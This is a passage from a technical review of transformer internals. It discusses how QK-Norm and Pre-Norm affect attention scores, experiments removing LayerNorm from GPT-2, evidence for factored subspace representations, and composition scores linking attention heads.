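which is the unnormalised score times one number for the query and one for the key. Rotary encoding doesn't disturb the cancellation, since rotations preserve length.

A bias added to the key, or one inside a LayerNorm before $W_K$, does not scale with $s_t$, so the normalised key still depends on $s_t$. The small constant $\epsilon$ in RMSNorm also leaves some dependence. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, show that the sensitivity of a normalised key to its original length falls with the cube of that length. With their setting of $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, doubling a key whose entries are typically of size 1 changes the normalised key by less than one part in a million.

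The values keep the shared scale factor, because QK-Norm doesn't normalise them. Each value is $v_t = s_t\, W_V\, y_t$, so information that the head doesn't read still affects how strongly the head copies a token. Suppose $W_V$ keeps the position coordinates in the two-token example. If the identity part of $A$ grows from 2 to 3, the length of $A$ rises from $\sqrt5$ to $\sqrt{10}$, and the position coordinates copied from $A$ shrink by 29%, while the attention weights stay at 55% and 45%.

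If the head gives all its attention to one token, the token's scale factor only changes the length of the message. A later head that reads only that message would cancel the difference through its own QK-Norm. But if the head spreads its attention over several tokens, the scale factors change the proportions in which it mixes them, and a later normalisation can't undo that.

Tao and colleagues list Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 among the models with QK-Norm. This doesn't establish that the cancellation matters for those models, because a design with QK-Norm can place its other normalisation layers after the attention layer. The models that Tao and colleagues trained themselves have an RMSNorm before each attention block, so the versions with QK-Norm have both kinds of normalisation.

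### Features that share a key

QK-Norm stops the rest of the residual stream from affecting what a head reads from its subspace, but it makes the features within that subspace affect one another. Each feature that contributes to a key also affects the key's length, so normalising the key rescales the contributions of the other features.

Grouped-query attention makes this more likely. In the earlier version of the example with shared keys, $W_K$ kept all four coordinates, and a head ignored identity only because its query was zero there. The keys' lengths are $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt2$, so with QK-Norm the head's scores become 0.447 and 0.566, the same reversal that Pre-Norm caused.

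The effect of QK-Norm also depends on how many heads it normalises together. According to Han and colleagues, common implementations compute a separate length for each head. Tao and colleagues' models compute one length for the keys of all heads in a layer. The keys of a head that reads only position are then divided by a length that depends on everything the other heads in the layer read, even though the head's own $W_K$ maps all of it to zero.

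| Normalisation | What $W_K$ keeps | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Position | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pre-Norm | Position | 0.447 | 0.566 |
| Pre-Norm and QK-Norm per head | Position | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pre-Norm and QK-Norm per head | First position coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Pre-Norm and QK-Norm per head | Position and identity, for shared keys | 0.447 | 0.566 |
| Pre-Norm and QK-Norm across heads | Position in this head, identity in another | 0.447 | 0.566 |

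Latent attention avoids one such coupling. Han and colleagues normalise the part of the key that carries rotary encoding separately from the part that carries content, so a token with unusually strong content doesn't weaken its own positional term.

Averaging steadies the length of a single head's key less than the length of the whole residual vector, because fewer components contribute to the key. QK-Norm may therefore replace a small disturbance from the whole stream with a larger one from a few features. The model can adapt to either during training, since both are fixed functions of the token's vector.

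The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ also no longer fully determines where a head attends, because the scores now depend on the lengths of $W_Q x$ and $W_K y_t$ too. Compensating changes to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can alter these lengths while leaving $W_{QK}$ the same. The null-space condition becomes stricter, because a change to a key that is orthogonal to every possible query still affects the key's length. In general, only changes to $y_t$ in the null space of $W_K$ are harmless.

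### What the lengths are good for

On the addition task of Menary and colleagues, the better separability of QKV-Norm did not lead to better results:

| Test sums | Pre-Norm accuracy | QKV-Norm accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Intermediate complexity, not seen in training | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Higher complexity | 66.7% | 46.8% |

Menary and colleagues infer that the QKV-Norm model learned solutions less suited to the task. They had expected interference from Pre-Norm to show up especially on unfamiliar inputs, so this result counts against the idea that it is a serious handicap there. But QKV-Norm changes several things at once, including the scale of the values, and we can't tell from the comparison which of them hurt performance.

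One candidate is the loss of query and key lengths. *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes their effects. A longer query sharpens a token's attention, while a longer key gets more attention from every query that points roughly the same way. The paper proposes normalising only the keys, so that query length can still control how sharp each token's attention is. In a model with Pre-Norm and no biases, this removes the shared scale factor from the keys, where it can change the order of the scores, and keeps it in the queries, where it can't.

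They tested the idea on a small retrieval task. Each input is a sequence of vectors, each made up of random numbers and a label. In one vector the random numbers come from a different distribution, and the model has to find that vector and output its label. About half the samples also allow a shortcut, because the target vector lies close to a fixed point. They trained a one-layer model with 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. With only the keys normalised, 58% of the runs found the general solution, compared with almost none with QK-Norm.

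Govindarajan and colleagues attribute QK-Norm's failure to the loss of vector lengths, which partly reveal an unusual distribution. This can't be the full explanation, because their own method also discards the key lengths. Query lengths don't supply the missing information either. The model reads its answer from a special classification token, and with a single layer, that token's query is the same for every input. Its length is therefore a constant, which the learned scales in the QK-Norm variants could replace. More likely, QK-Norm made the solution harder to find in training.

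The differences on real data are smaller. In a small image classifier trained on ImageNet, normalising only the keys gave 73.4% accuracy, normalising neither gave 72.6%, and three forms of QK-Norm gave between 71.6% and 72.5%. A language model with 90 million parameters had a test perplexity of 28.48 with normalised keys, 28.62 with QK-Norm and 28.85 with neither. So at this size QK-Norm made the image model somewhat less accurate but did not hurt the language model.

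Tao and colleagues tested more directly whether language models use key lengths. In trained models with 190 million parameters, they swapped the lengths of keys at the same position in different texts and left the directions unchanged. The loss rose by 0.188 in the model without QK-Norm and by only 0.0001 in the model with it. The second rise was almost guaranteed to be tiny, because QK-Norm had already made the lengths almost equal.

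A finer version of the test swapped key lengths separately for each head, which raised the loss by 0.77 without QK-Norm and by 0.63 with it. QK-Norm in these models normalises all heads jointly, so an individual head's key can still vary in length, and the QK-Norm model evidently relies on that variation. Swapping query lengths across all heads jointly raised the loss by 0.017 in the model without QK-Norm, which fits the more limited role of query lengths.

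Under Pre-Norm, a key's length is proportional to $|W_K\, y_t| / |y_t|$. The numerator measures how much the token contains of what the head reads, while the denominator also depends on everything else in the token. Swapping lengths disturbs both, so the resulting rise in loss doesn't show which information the lengths carry.

Dehghankar and Asudeh (2026), in *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, report that key lengths in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranged from 0.37 to 923 on one short prompt and its continuation. Most of this variation is between layers, whose average key lengths differ by a factor of 17. The averages for different positions differ by a factor of only 1.4, and only differences between tokens can change which key scores highest within a head. The position averages are taken over layers and heads, which could hide larger differences in individual heads, so 1.4 isn't an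 upper limit.

If QK-Norm threw away valuable information, one would expect it to raise the loss. Tao and colleagues trained models of five sizes and found little sign of this:

| Parameters | Loss without QK-Norm | Loss with QK-Norm | Loss with QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
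| 7 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

Tao and colleagues base their argument on the last column. *QK-MAP* takes linear readings of the token's vector, computes the sine and cosine of each, and builds the queries and keys from the results. These sines and cosines form a vector of fixed length, but their values change when the input is scaled. Tao and colleagues therefore attribute the lower loss to preserving information about the input's magnitude.

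That explanation is incomplete, because in these models an RMSNorm before the attention block gives every vector the same overall length, apart from the effect of the learned gain. This leaves no independent overall magnitude for QK-MAP to encode. The relative sizes of the features remain, but QK-MAP also adds a nonlinear step before the queries and keys, which could lower the loss by itself. Its advantage over QK-Norm also shrinks from 0.12 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, which was trained on only 20 billion tokens. QK-MAP doesn't help with separability, because the shared scale factor is inside the sines and cosines and no longer cancels.

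### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

One can also ask how much a trained model depends on token-specific scaling by taking it away. Heimersheim did this for GPT-2 small. He replaced the token-specific standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, which leaves a linear map plus a constant. Because the model breaks if this happens everywhere at once, he proceeded in stages:

1. He fine-tuned the model for about 200 steps with all its LayerNorms in place.
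2. He froze the scale before the MLP layers one layer at a time and kept training in between.
3. He did the same for the inputs to the queries and keys, then for the inputs to the values, and finally for the normalisation before the output.
4. Up to this point, first tokens and end-of-text markers had their own average, because their vectors are much longer. He removed these exceptions last.

The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. On The Pile, a large collection of texts, the resulting model had a loss of 2.900, compared with 2.850 for a model fine-tuned the same way but with LayerNorm. Heimersheim estimates that the difference is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

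*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extends the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. The larger models needed an extra training penalty on differences between the standard deviations of different tokens. On a version of The Pile without sequences containing tokens that the fine-tuning data lacked, the losses were:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
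|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Without LayerNorm, the XL model's loss is about 0.03 higher than the original model's. Part of this increase comes from the fine-tuning itself, since the loss is only 0.017 higher than that of the model fine-tuned with LayerNorm. For the large model, this second gap is 0.009. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small lasting benefit.

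However, on the unfiltered Pile, XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Token-specific scaling may therefore matter little for ordinary text but a great deal for unusual inputs, where vectors could reach lengths that never occurred in fine-tuning.

Because these models use a fixed scale, linear independence is enough to make subspaces separable, just as it is without normalisation. The results show that a language model can work almost as well under these conditions as with Pre-Norm.

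Removing LayerNorm improved one common interpretability method and left another unchanged. *Direct logit attribution* estimates the direct contribution of a single component, such as a head, to the model's output. It holds the final LayerNorm's scale fixed, although removing the component would change that scale. For the heads of the original GPT-2 small, the estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, as it must be when the last step is linear. This test concerns only the final normalisation, so it does not measure errors in attention scores.

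*Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another input. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm was a main source of its errors. On 480 prompts that test whether the model picks the right name, the estimates for the residual stream were no better without LayerNorm. The method's errors probably come mainly from other nonlinear steps, such as softmax and the MLP layers, rather than from LayerNorm's shared scale factor.

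Fine-tuning shows that a good solution without token-specific scaling exists close to GPT-2's original weights. Heimersheim takes the success of fine-tuning as evidence that researchers who treat LayerNorm's scale as fixed probably don't miss important behaviour in the original model. That is a stronger claim, and the original model does need its token-specific scales.

Fine-tuning also changed some of the properties in question. The extra penalty pushes token vectors towards equal lengths, which is the condition that makes Pre-Norm harmless. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between 300 and 500, and the share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token drops from 55% to 45%. The change in length also appeared in runs without the penalty.

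Removing LayerNorm eliminated at least one mechanism. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP layer adjust the model's confidence through the scale of the final LayerNorm. Removing their contribution raises the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but has no effect in the version without LayerNorm, whose predictions are also more confident overall. These neurons already had a weaker effect in the model fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place, so some differences from the original are not due to removing LayerNorm.

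## Whether trained models keep information in separate subspaces

A head can read one subspace on its own only if the model stores its information in linearly independent subspaces, and Pre-Norm adds stricter conditions on angles and lengths. The architecture doesn't guarantee these conditions, so whether a model meets them depends on training. The similar vector lengths in the addition models are only a hint that it does. More direct evidence comes from models trained on artificial data, where researchers already know the parts, and from language models, where researchers have to find them.

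### Data built from independent parts

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes that run side by side. At each step, each process changes its internal state and emits a symbol. Three of the processes have three possible symbols each, and the other two have four. The five symbols together make one token, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. The model receives only the token's number, such as 347, with no indication that it stands for five separate symbols.

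To predict the next token well, the model has to estimate the hidden states from the tokens so far. There are two natural ways to store these estimates, which a smaller case with two processes of two states each can illustrate. Let $p$ be the probability that the first process is in its first state, and $q$ the same for the second process. A *joint representation* stores the probability of every combination:

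$$\big(pq,\quad p(1-q),\quad (1-p)q,\quad (1-p)(1-q)\big)$$

These four numbers add up to one, so they vary in three dimensions. A *factored representation* stores only $p$ and $q$, along separate directions. It loses nothing if the two states are independent given the tokens so far, because the four numbers can then be computed from $p$ and $q$. If the states are correlated, it loses information. For example, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5 when the states are independent fair coin flips, but they can also both be 0.5 when the states always match, so $p$ and $q$ alone can't distinguish the two cases.

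In the experiment, the estimate for each of the five processes has two degrees of freedom. A joint representation therefore needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, and a factored one needs $5 \times 2 = 10$.

A linear regression from the residual stream recovered the estimates for all five processes accurately. This doesn't show which representation the model uses, because the regression would also work on a joint representation. In the small example, the first two entries of the joint representation add up to $p$ whatever $q$ is. Shai and colleagues also point out that accurate regression doesn't imply orthogonal subspaces.

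The number of dimensions is more informative. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the variance in the activations. After training, it took 11, close to the 10 predicted for a factored representation and far below the 135 predicted for a joint one. The main model's residual stream has only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but a model with 480 dimensions also tended toward the factored one.

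Shai and colleagues found each process's subspace by varying that process's symbols, keeping the other four sequences fixed, and recording the directions in which the activations moved. They then compared the subspaces in two ways.

In one comparison, the five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when combined. The paper takes this as a sign of approximate orthogonality, but the count is weak evidence about angles, because dimensions add up whenever subspaces are linearly independent. For example, two lines 10 degrees apart also span two dimensions.

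The other comparison does measure angles. For two subspaces of dimension $k$, the overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between them. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. During training, the overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the two strongest directions of each, which is the number the theory predicts. A low value is not remarkable in itself, since two random planes in 120 dimensions have an average overlap of only 0.017. However, the overlaps were substantial before training, so training did move the subspaces apart.

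These measurements come from the output of the last block, which no attention head reads. The trained token embeddings are more relevant to attention because the first attention layer reads them. The embeddings vary in about 12 dimensions, and each of the strongest directions relates mostly to one process, so the separation begins before the first attention layer.

Even so, it probably falls short of what Pre-Norm requires. These models use Pre-Norm, and the estimates for a three-state process are spread over a triangle. Points in a plane can all be the same distance from the origin only if they lie on a circle, so the length of each process's part varies. The shared scale factor then gives every head some information about every process, unless the remaining dimensions offset this variation.

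### When the parts are not independent

Shai and colleagues also tested a chain in which each process depends on the symbols from the processes before it. Given the observed tokens, a model can still update its estimate for each process separately. The trained model again used about 10 dimensions. Parts can therefore be statistically dependent in the data and still have compact, separate representations.

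In a harder test, each token had probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by a random one. The model can't identify the replaced tokens, and each one is misleading about all five processes at once. The errors in the five estimates therefore become correlated, and a factored representation can't capture that correlation.

At every noise level up to 50%, the models first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to 10 when noise was 5% or less, but at higher levels they slowly added dimensions, which improved their predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factored representations, even when these make predictions somewhat less accurate.

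The order of learning could also have a simpler cause. If the separate estimates account for most of the achievable improvement, a model would learn them first and add the correlations later, even without any preference for separate subspaces. Recurrent networks, which have no attention heads, also developed representations closer to the factored form, though less sharply in some sizes and variants. The requirements of attention heads therefore can't be the only reason models factor their representations.

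### Finding subspaces without labels

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for subspaces using only a model's activations, because nobody has a list of the hidden parts of natural language.

They observe that many features exclude each other. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other word. Such features can share a few dimensions with little interference, while features that occur together need more separation. A model could then store more features than it has dimensions while keeping whole groups of features separable.

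One toy model learned to store two groups of features in separate subspaces. It had to fit 40 features into 12 dimensions, in two groups of 20, with at most one active feature per group. After training, features within a group overlapped, but features from different groups were orthogonal. A head that read one group's subspace would get no interference from the other group, although features in the same group could still produce similar keys. The groups were less orthogonal when each was inactive 75% of the time, because they were then rarely active together.

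Their method, *neighbour distance minimisation*, searches for such groups as follows:

1. Run the model on text and collect residual vectors from one layer.
2. Multiply every vector by the same orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects the space, and cut the new coordinates into equal groups. GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates give 24 groups of 32.
3. Within each group, find the nearest neighbour of each vector, looking only at that group's coordinates. A vector can have different neighbours in different groups.
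4. Adjust $R$ to reduce the average distance to these neighbours, while keeping it orthogonal.
5. From time to time, estimate the *mutual information* between groups, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Merge pairs above a threshold, and stop when there are none left.

Suppose one group of coordinates encodes only the current token and another encodes only the position. In the first group, a vector then has close neighbours wherever the same token occurs. If each group mixes the two, a close neighbour has to match in both token and position, which is much rarer. Distances to the nearest neighbours are therefore smaller when token and position are in separate groups.

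The statistical argument uses *total correlation*, a measure of dependence among several groups:

$$C = \sum_{s} H(X_s) - H(X_1, \dots, X_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is lower when points are more concentrated. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole vector, so lowering the sum of the groups' entropies lowers $C$ by the same amount. One can estimate entropy from distances to nearest neighbours, so shrinking those distances should make the groups less dependent.

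For points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, the coordinates along the sides are independent, and each has an entropy of 0 in natural units. Turning the axes by 45 degrees raises each coordinate's entropy to 0.153, so $C$ rises from 0 to 0.307. Entropy can therefore distinguish the two sets of axes, but principal component analysis can't, because it uses only variances and correlations, and the coordinates are uncorrelated in both cases.

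The method only approximates this argument, because standard entropy estimates average the logarithm of the distance and multiply that average by the group's dimension, while the training objective uses plain distances. Huang and Hahn call the connection heuristic, but they measured a clear drop in mutual information between groups after training.

### Tests on known circuits and larger models

Earlier work established where GPT-2 small keeps certain information while solving two tasks. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a changed input and measured the effect on the answer. If a subspace holds the changed information, replacing it should account for most of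 the effect.

They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one subspace has nearly all of the effect. They computed it for the raw effects, and again after dividing them by each subspace's dimension or variance, so that a partition couldn't score high just by having one very large subspace. Across five tests, their method averaged 0.71. Subspaces built from clusters of sparse-autoencoder features averaged 0.56, principal components 0.32 or 0.38 depending on their order, and random rotations 0.21.

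The clearest case was the record of the previous token, which induction heads use. Replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 3.60 logits (the raw scores behind its predictions), while replacing the next most effective subspace lowered it by 0.03. In the task with years, replacing one subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, and replacing the next lowered it by 5. Other information was more spread out. For the repeated name in a later layer, the raw coefficient was 0.50, below the 0.6 that the researchers consider satisfactory.

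Huang and Hahn chose their settings using the same five tests that produced their average score of 0.71, which inflates that score. The 24 combinations of settings they tried scored between 0.52 and 0.71, but 22 of them beat the best alternative method. Collecting activations from a different set of texts lowered the best result to 0.61.

They also inspected the 11 subspaces found after GPT-2 small's fifth layer by looking up which texts produce similar vectors in each. One 32-dimensional subspace holds position, another holds the previous token, and another holds the general topic. But five of the 11 hold slightly different information about the last few tokens, and two have no clear interpretation. So the information is only partly separated, either because the model doesn't fully separate it or because the partition doesn't fully capture the separation.

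For larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict what the model knows, such as a text that claims Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asks which prize he won. Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose stream has 1,536 dimensions, repeated the claim about 60% of the time. When they replaced one 256-dimensional subspace with its value from a prompt about an invented person, for whom the model has no stored knowledge, the model repeated the claim every time. Disrupting the claim through the same subspace did not change the answers. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the claim. They found similar subspaces in Gemma-2-2B.

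These results show that some subspaces affect one kind of behaviour and not another. But the effects pass through all later layers before they reach the answer, so the results don't show that any one head reads a single subspace. Huang and Hahn propose comparing the subspaces with the heads' weight matrices as a next step.

### Position and content in real language models

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used averages to separate position from content. They collected vectors from thousands of texts and split the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

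$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all vectors, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over text $c$ minus $\mu$. The last term is the remainder. These definitions don't force the position and context parts to be orthogonal, so the angle between them is a finding about the model. For example, if every vector lay on one line, both parts would lie on that line too.

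| Model | Average cosine between position and context parts | Estimated dimensions of the position part | Size of the position part relative to the centred vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.04–0.05 | 11–12 | 0.76–0.84 |
| BERT | 0.04–0.05 | 13 | 0.76–0.78 |
| BLOOM | 0.15–0.16 | 10 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Llama 2 | 0.19–0.32 | 9 | 0.07–0.21 |

The ranges cover different collections of text, and each figure is an average over layers. A cosine of 0.05 means an angle of about 87 degrees, and 0.32 means about 72 degrees. GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model, add a position vector to the stream. Llama 2 and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, don't, so any position information in their streams comes from attention. The separation is weaker in those two models, which also have less position information to separate.

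Song and Zhong call the two parts nearly orthogonal, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. If the averages ignore the sign of the cosine, as their stated range of 0 to 1 suggests, random directions would give about 0.03 in GPT-2 small and at most 0.012 in Llama 2. GPT-2 is therefore slightly above chance, and Llama 2 is far above it.

A head that reads the whole position subspace also picks up more of the context part than a single pairwise cosine would indicate. If the overlap in GPT-2 is spread evenly over 12 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 with each position vector puts about a fifth of the context part's length inside the position subspace. The head picks up this overlap unless its weights compensate for it.

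The context part is an average over a whole text, so it mostly reflects the topic rather than token identity. The particular word at each position falls largely into the remainder. A small angle between position and a word's identity could therefore go unnoticed in these figures. The low covariance that Kamoda and colleagues measured for GPT-2's embeddings is better evidence on this point, but it covers only the input to the first layer.

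Latent attention separates position from content partly by design, because it carries rotary encoding in a separate part of the key. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) tested what remains in the other part by training linear classifiers on the 128-dimensional latent vector and the 512-dimensional residual stream of one such model. On entities, classifiers trained on the latent vector were 99% to 100% as accurate as those trained on the residual stream. They were 13% to 22% accurate at identifying which of 16 ranges a token's position fell in, compared with about 6% for guessing.

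The 22% accuracy is more than three times the chance rate, though the paper describes it as close to chance. Accuracy from the full residual stream was only 37%. The latent vector therefore contains some position information, but much less than entity information. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) builds text encoders with separate streams for position and meaning, and cites the near-orthogonality reported by Song and Zhong as a reason to try this.

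### Orthogonal by construction

Any vector from any model can be split into orthogonal parts by choosing a set of perpendicular axes and sorting them into groups. The parts are orthogonal because the axes were chosen to be perpendicular, so their orthogonality is not evidence about the effects of training.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) applies a decomposition of this type to 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The first part is the component of the residual vector along the output direction of the token the model is about to predict. The second is the component of the remainder along the directions in which prompts differ most, the third is the component along the directions in which they differ next most, and the fourth is everything else. The four parts are orthogonal by construction, so their orthogonality is not a finding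 of the study.

Guda reports some findings that the construction doesn't guarantee. Disturbing the group of directions with the most variation changed the generated text immediately, while disturbing the next group changed it several tokens later. The remaining directions were also necessary for generation, although they are only weakly aligned with the output. But these experiments measured changes in the generated text, so they don't rule out a head that mixes two of the groups.

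The part along the predicted token's direction can't be one head's read subspace in the usual sense, because its direction changes with the prediction while $W_K$ stays fixed. To read this part for every possible prediction, $W_K$ would have to keep the span of all the tokens' output directions, which normally has far more dimensions than a head's 64 or 128.

Huang and Hahn's partitions are also orthogonal by construction, because $R$ is orthogonal. If a model stored two variables in linearly independent subspaces 60 degrees apart, no such partition could give each variable exactly its own group. Their evidence for separate subspaces is the lower mutual information and the concentrated effects of replacing a subspace.

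### Testing whether heads use the parts separately

Even if two subspaces are truly orthogonal, a head may not read one without the other. Suppose a token's vector is $(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and have equal variance. One head computes its key as $a$ and another as $a + b$. Only the first head ignores $b$, but both receive the same activations, so a test on activations alone can't distinguish them.

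A test of reading has to include the head's weights. Write each candidate token's vector as $y_t = a_t + b_t$, where the head is supposed to read only $a_t$. Leaving normalisation aside, one can compare how much each part makes the scores differ between candidates for the same query:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big(x^\top W_{QK}\, b_t\big)}{\mathrm{Var}_t\big(x^\top W_{QK}\, a_t\big)}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0 for the first head and 1 for the second. Taking the variance over candidates removes contributions that softmax would cancel. Since heads do not read most directions anyway, the result should be compared with the result for random partitions into parts of the same sizes.

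Song and Zhong examined the weights of the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2. They set aside the diagonal of $W_{QK}$ and rotated the rest to match the axes of the position part. After they removed small values as noise, the large entries were concentrated in a small block that pairs position with position. This suggests that the heads treat position as a unit, but the omitted diagonal can still mix position with everything else. They also found that in more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position part of the score is highest at the query's own position for over 80% of positions. This doesn't show that the other parts of the score are small.

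*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures how much different heads' value and output matrices read from and write to the same subspaces, weighted by the data, and compares the results with those for random matrices weighted in the same way. This comparison concerns what heads copy, but a study of queries and keys could use the same design.

Replacing $b_t$ at the head's input with the corresponding part of another real token's vector would also test the effect of normalisation. This test needs a control that replaces $a_t$ and keeps $b_t$, because a head whose attention hardly changes in either case may be insensitive on those texts. Both replacements should use tokens whose scores are close, so that softmax can't hide the effect.

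## Finding shared subspaces between heads from their weights

To test whether a head reads one subspace on its own, we first need a candidate subspace, which we can look for in the weights without running the model on any text. If we ignore normalisation, an earlier head can directly affect a later head's attention only by writing along directions that the later head reads. Comparing the directions the earlier head writes with those the later head reads shows whether the earlier head could pass information to the later one, but not whether it does.

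### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a *composition score* for this comparison. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends it from pairs of heads to any component that writes to the residual stream and any that reads from it:

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For an earlier head, $W$ is $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which maps a token's vector to the message the head would copy from it. The choice of $R$ depends on what the message might change in the later head:

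- its keys (*key composition*), with $R = W_{QK}$
- its queries (*query composition*), with $R = W_{QK}^\top$
- its values (*value composition*), with $R$ equal to the later head's own $W_{OV}$

The induction circuit relies on key composition, because the induction head's keys contain what the previous-token head wrote.

The score is zero exactly when $RW = 0$, which means that everything the earlier head can write lies in the null space of $R$. For other values, the singular value decomposition shows what the score measures. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared singular values that belongs to its $k$-th reading direction, and $q_\ell$ the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th writing direction. If $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between these two directions, then

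$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Suppose a head writes along two orthogonal directions, $e_1$ with singular value 3 and $e_2$ with singular value 1. Their shares of the sum of squared singular values are 0.9 and 0.1. A later head reads $e_1$ with singular value 3 and $e_3$, a direction orthogonal to both, with singular value 1. The heads share only $e_1$, so $C^2 = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and $C = 0.9$. If the later head instead reads $e_1$ with singular value 1 and $e_3$ with singular value 3, the two subspaces are the same as before, but $C^2 = 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ and $C = 0.3$. A high score therefore requires strong writing and strong reading along the same directions.

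Wang proves that if one side's subspace has a random orientation, $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions, whatever the singular values are. For GPT-2 small this corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

Two heads can be perfectly connected through one direction and still score near this level. If each head spreads its strength evenly over 64 directions, and they share one direction exactly while the others are random, the expected score rises only from 0.036 to 0.039. Sharing all 64 directions raises it only to 0.125, because most pairs of directions within the same subspace are orthogonal. A score of 1 is possible only when each head uses a single direction.

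### Narrow channels in GPT-2

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied the score to GPT-2 small and the earlier name-completion task, in which the text mentions John twice and Mary once and should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that a duplicate-token head detects the repeated "John", and inhibition heads use this information to reduce a mover head's attention to "John". The mover head copies the name it attends to, which is then usually "Mary".

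The raw scores were noisy, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore split the writing head's $W_{OV}$ into its singular components, each of which writes along a single direction, and scored each component separately. When a head uses only one of its 64 directions to reach a particular reading head, the other 63 then no longer dilute the score.

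The results differed between the three kinds of composition:

- For query composition, one component of each inhibition head stood out. In head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), its score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.
- For value composition, two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out in their scores with the inhibition heads.
- For key composition, between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, no component stood out.

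The last result is likely due to the amount of information involved. The inhibition heads only have to indicate which of two names to avoid, and one or two dimensions can hold that. An induction head has to distinguish thousands of possible previous tokens, which can hardly fit in so few dimensions.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found clearer signs of key composition by comparing whole subspaces. Their measure sums the squared cosines of the principal angles between two subspaces and does not depend on singular values. In a two-layer model, it was large only for the two pairs that link a previous-token head to the strongest induction head, whereas the composition score was clearly high for only one of them. In GPT-2 small, it also linked two previous-token heads, 4.11 and 5.6, to induction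 heads.

The two measures broadly agree over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among the pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19, so the choice of measure matters most for the pairs a researcher would examine. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that a few large singular values can dominate the composition score. But their alternative counts weakly read directions as much as strongly read ones. It also compares the earlier head with $W_K$ alone, which includes key directions that no query can match.

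### Changing what the channels carry

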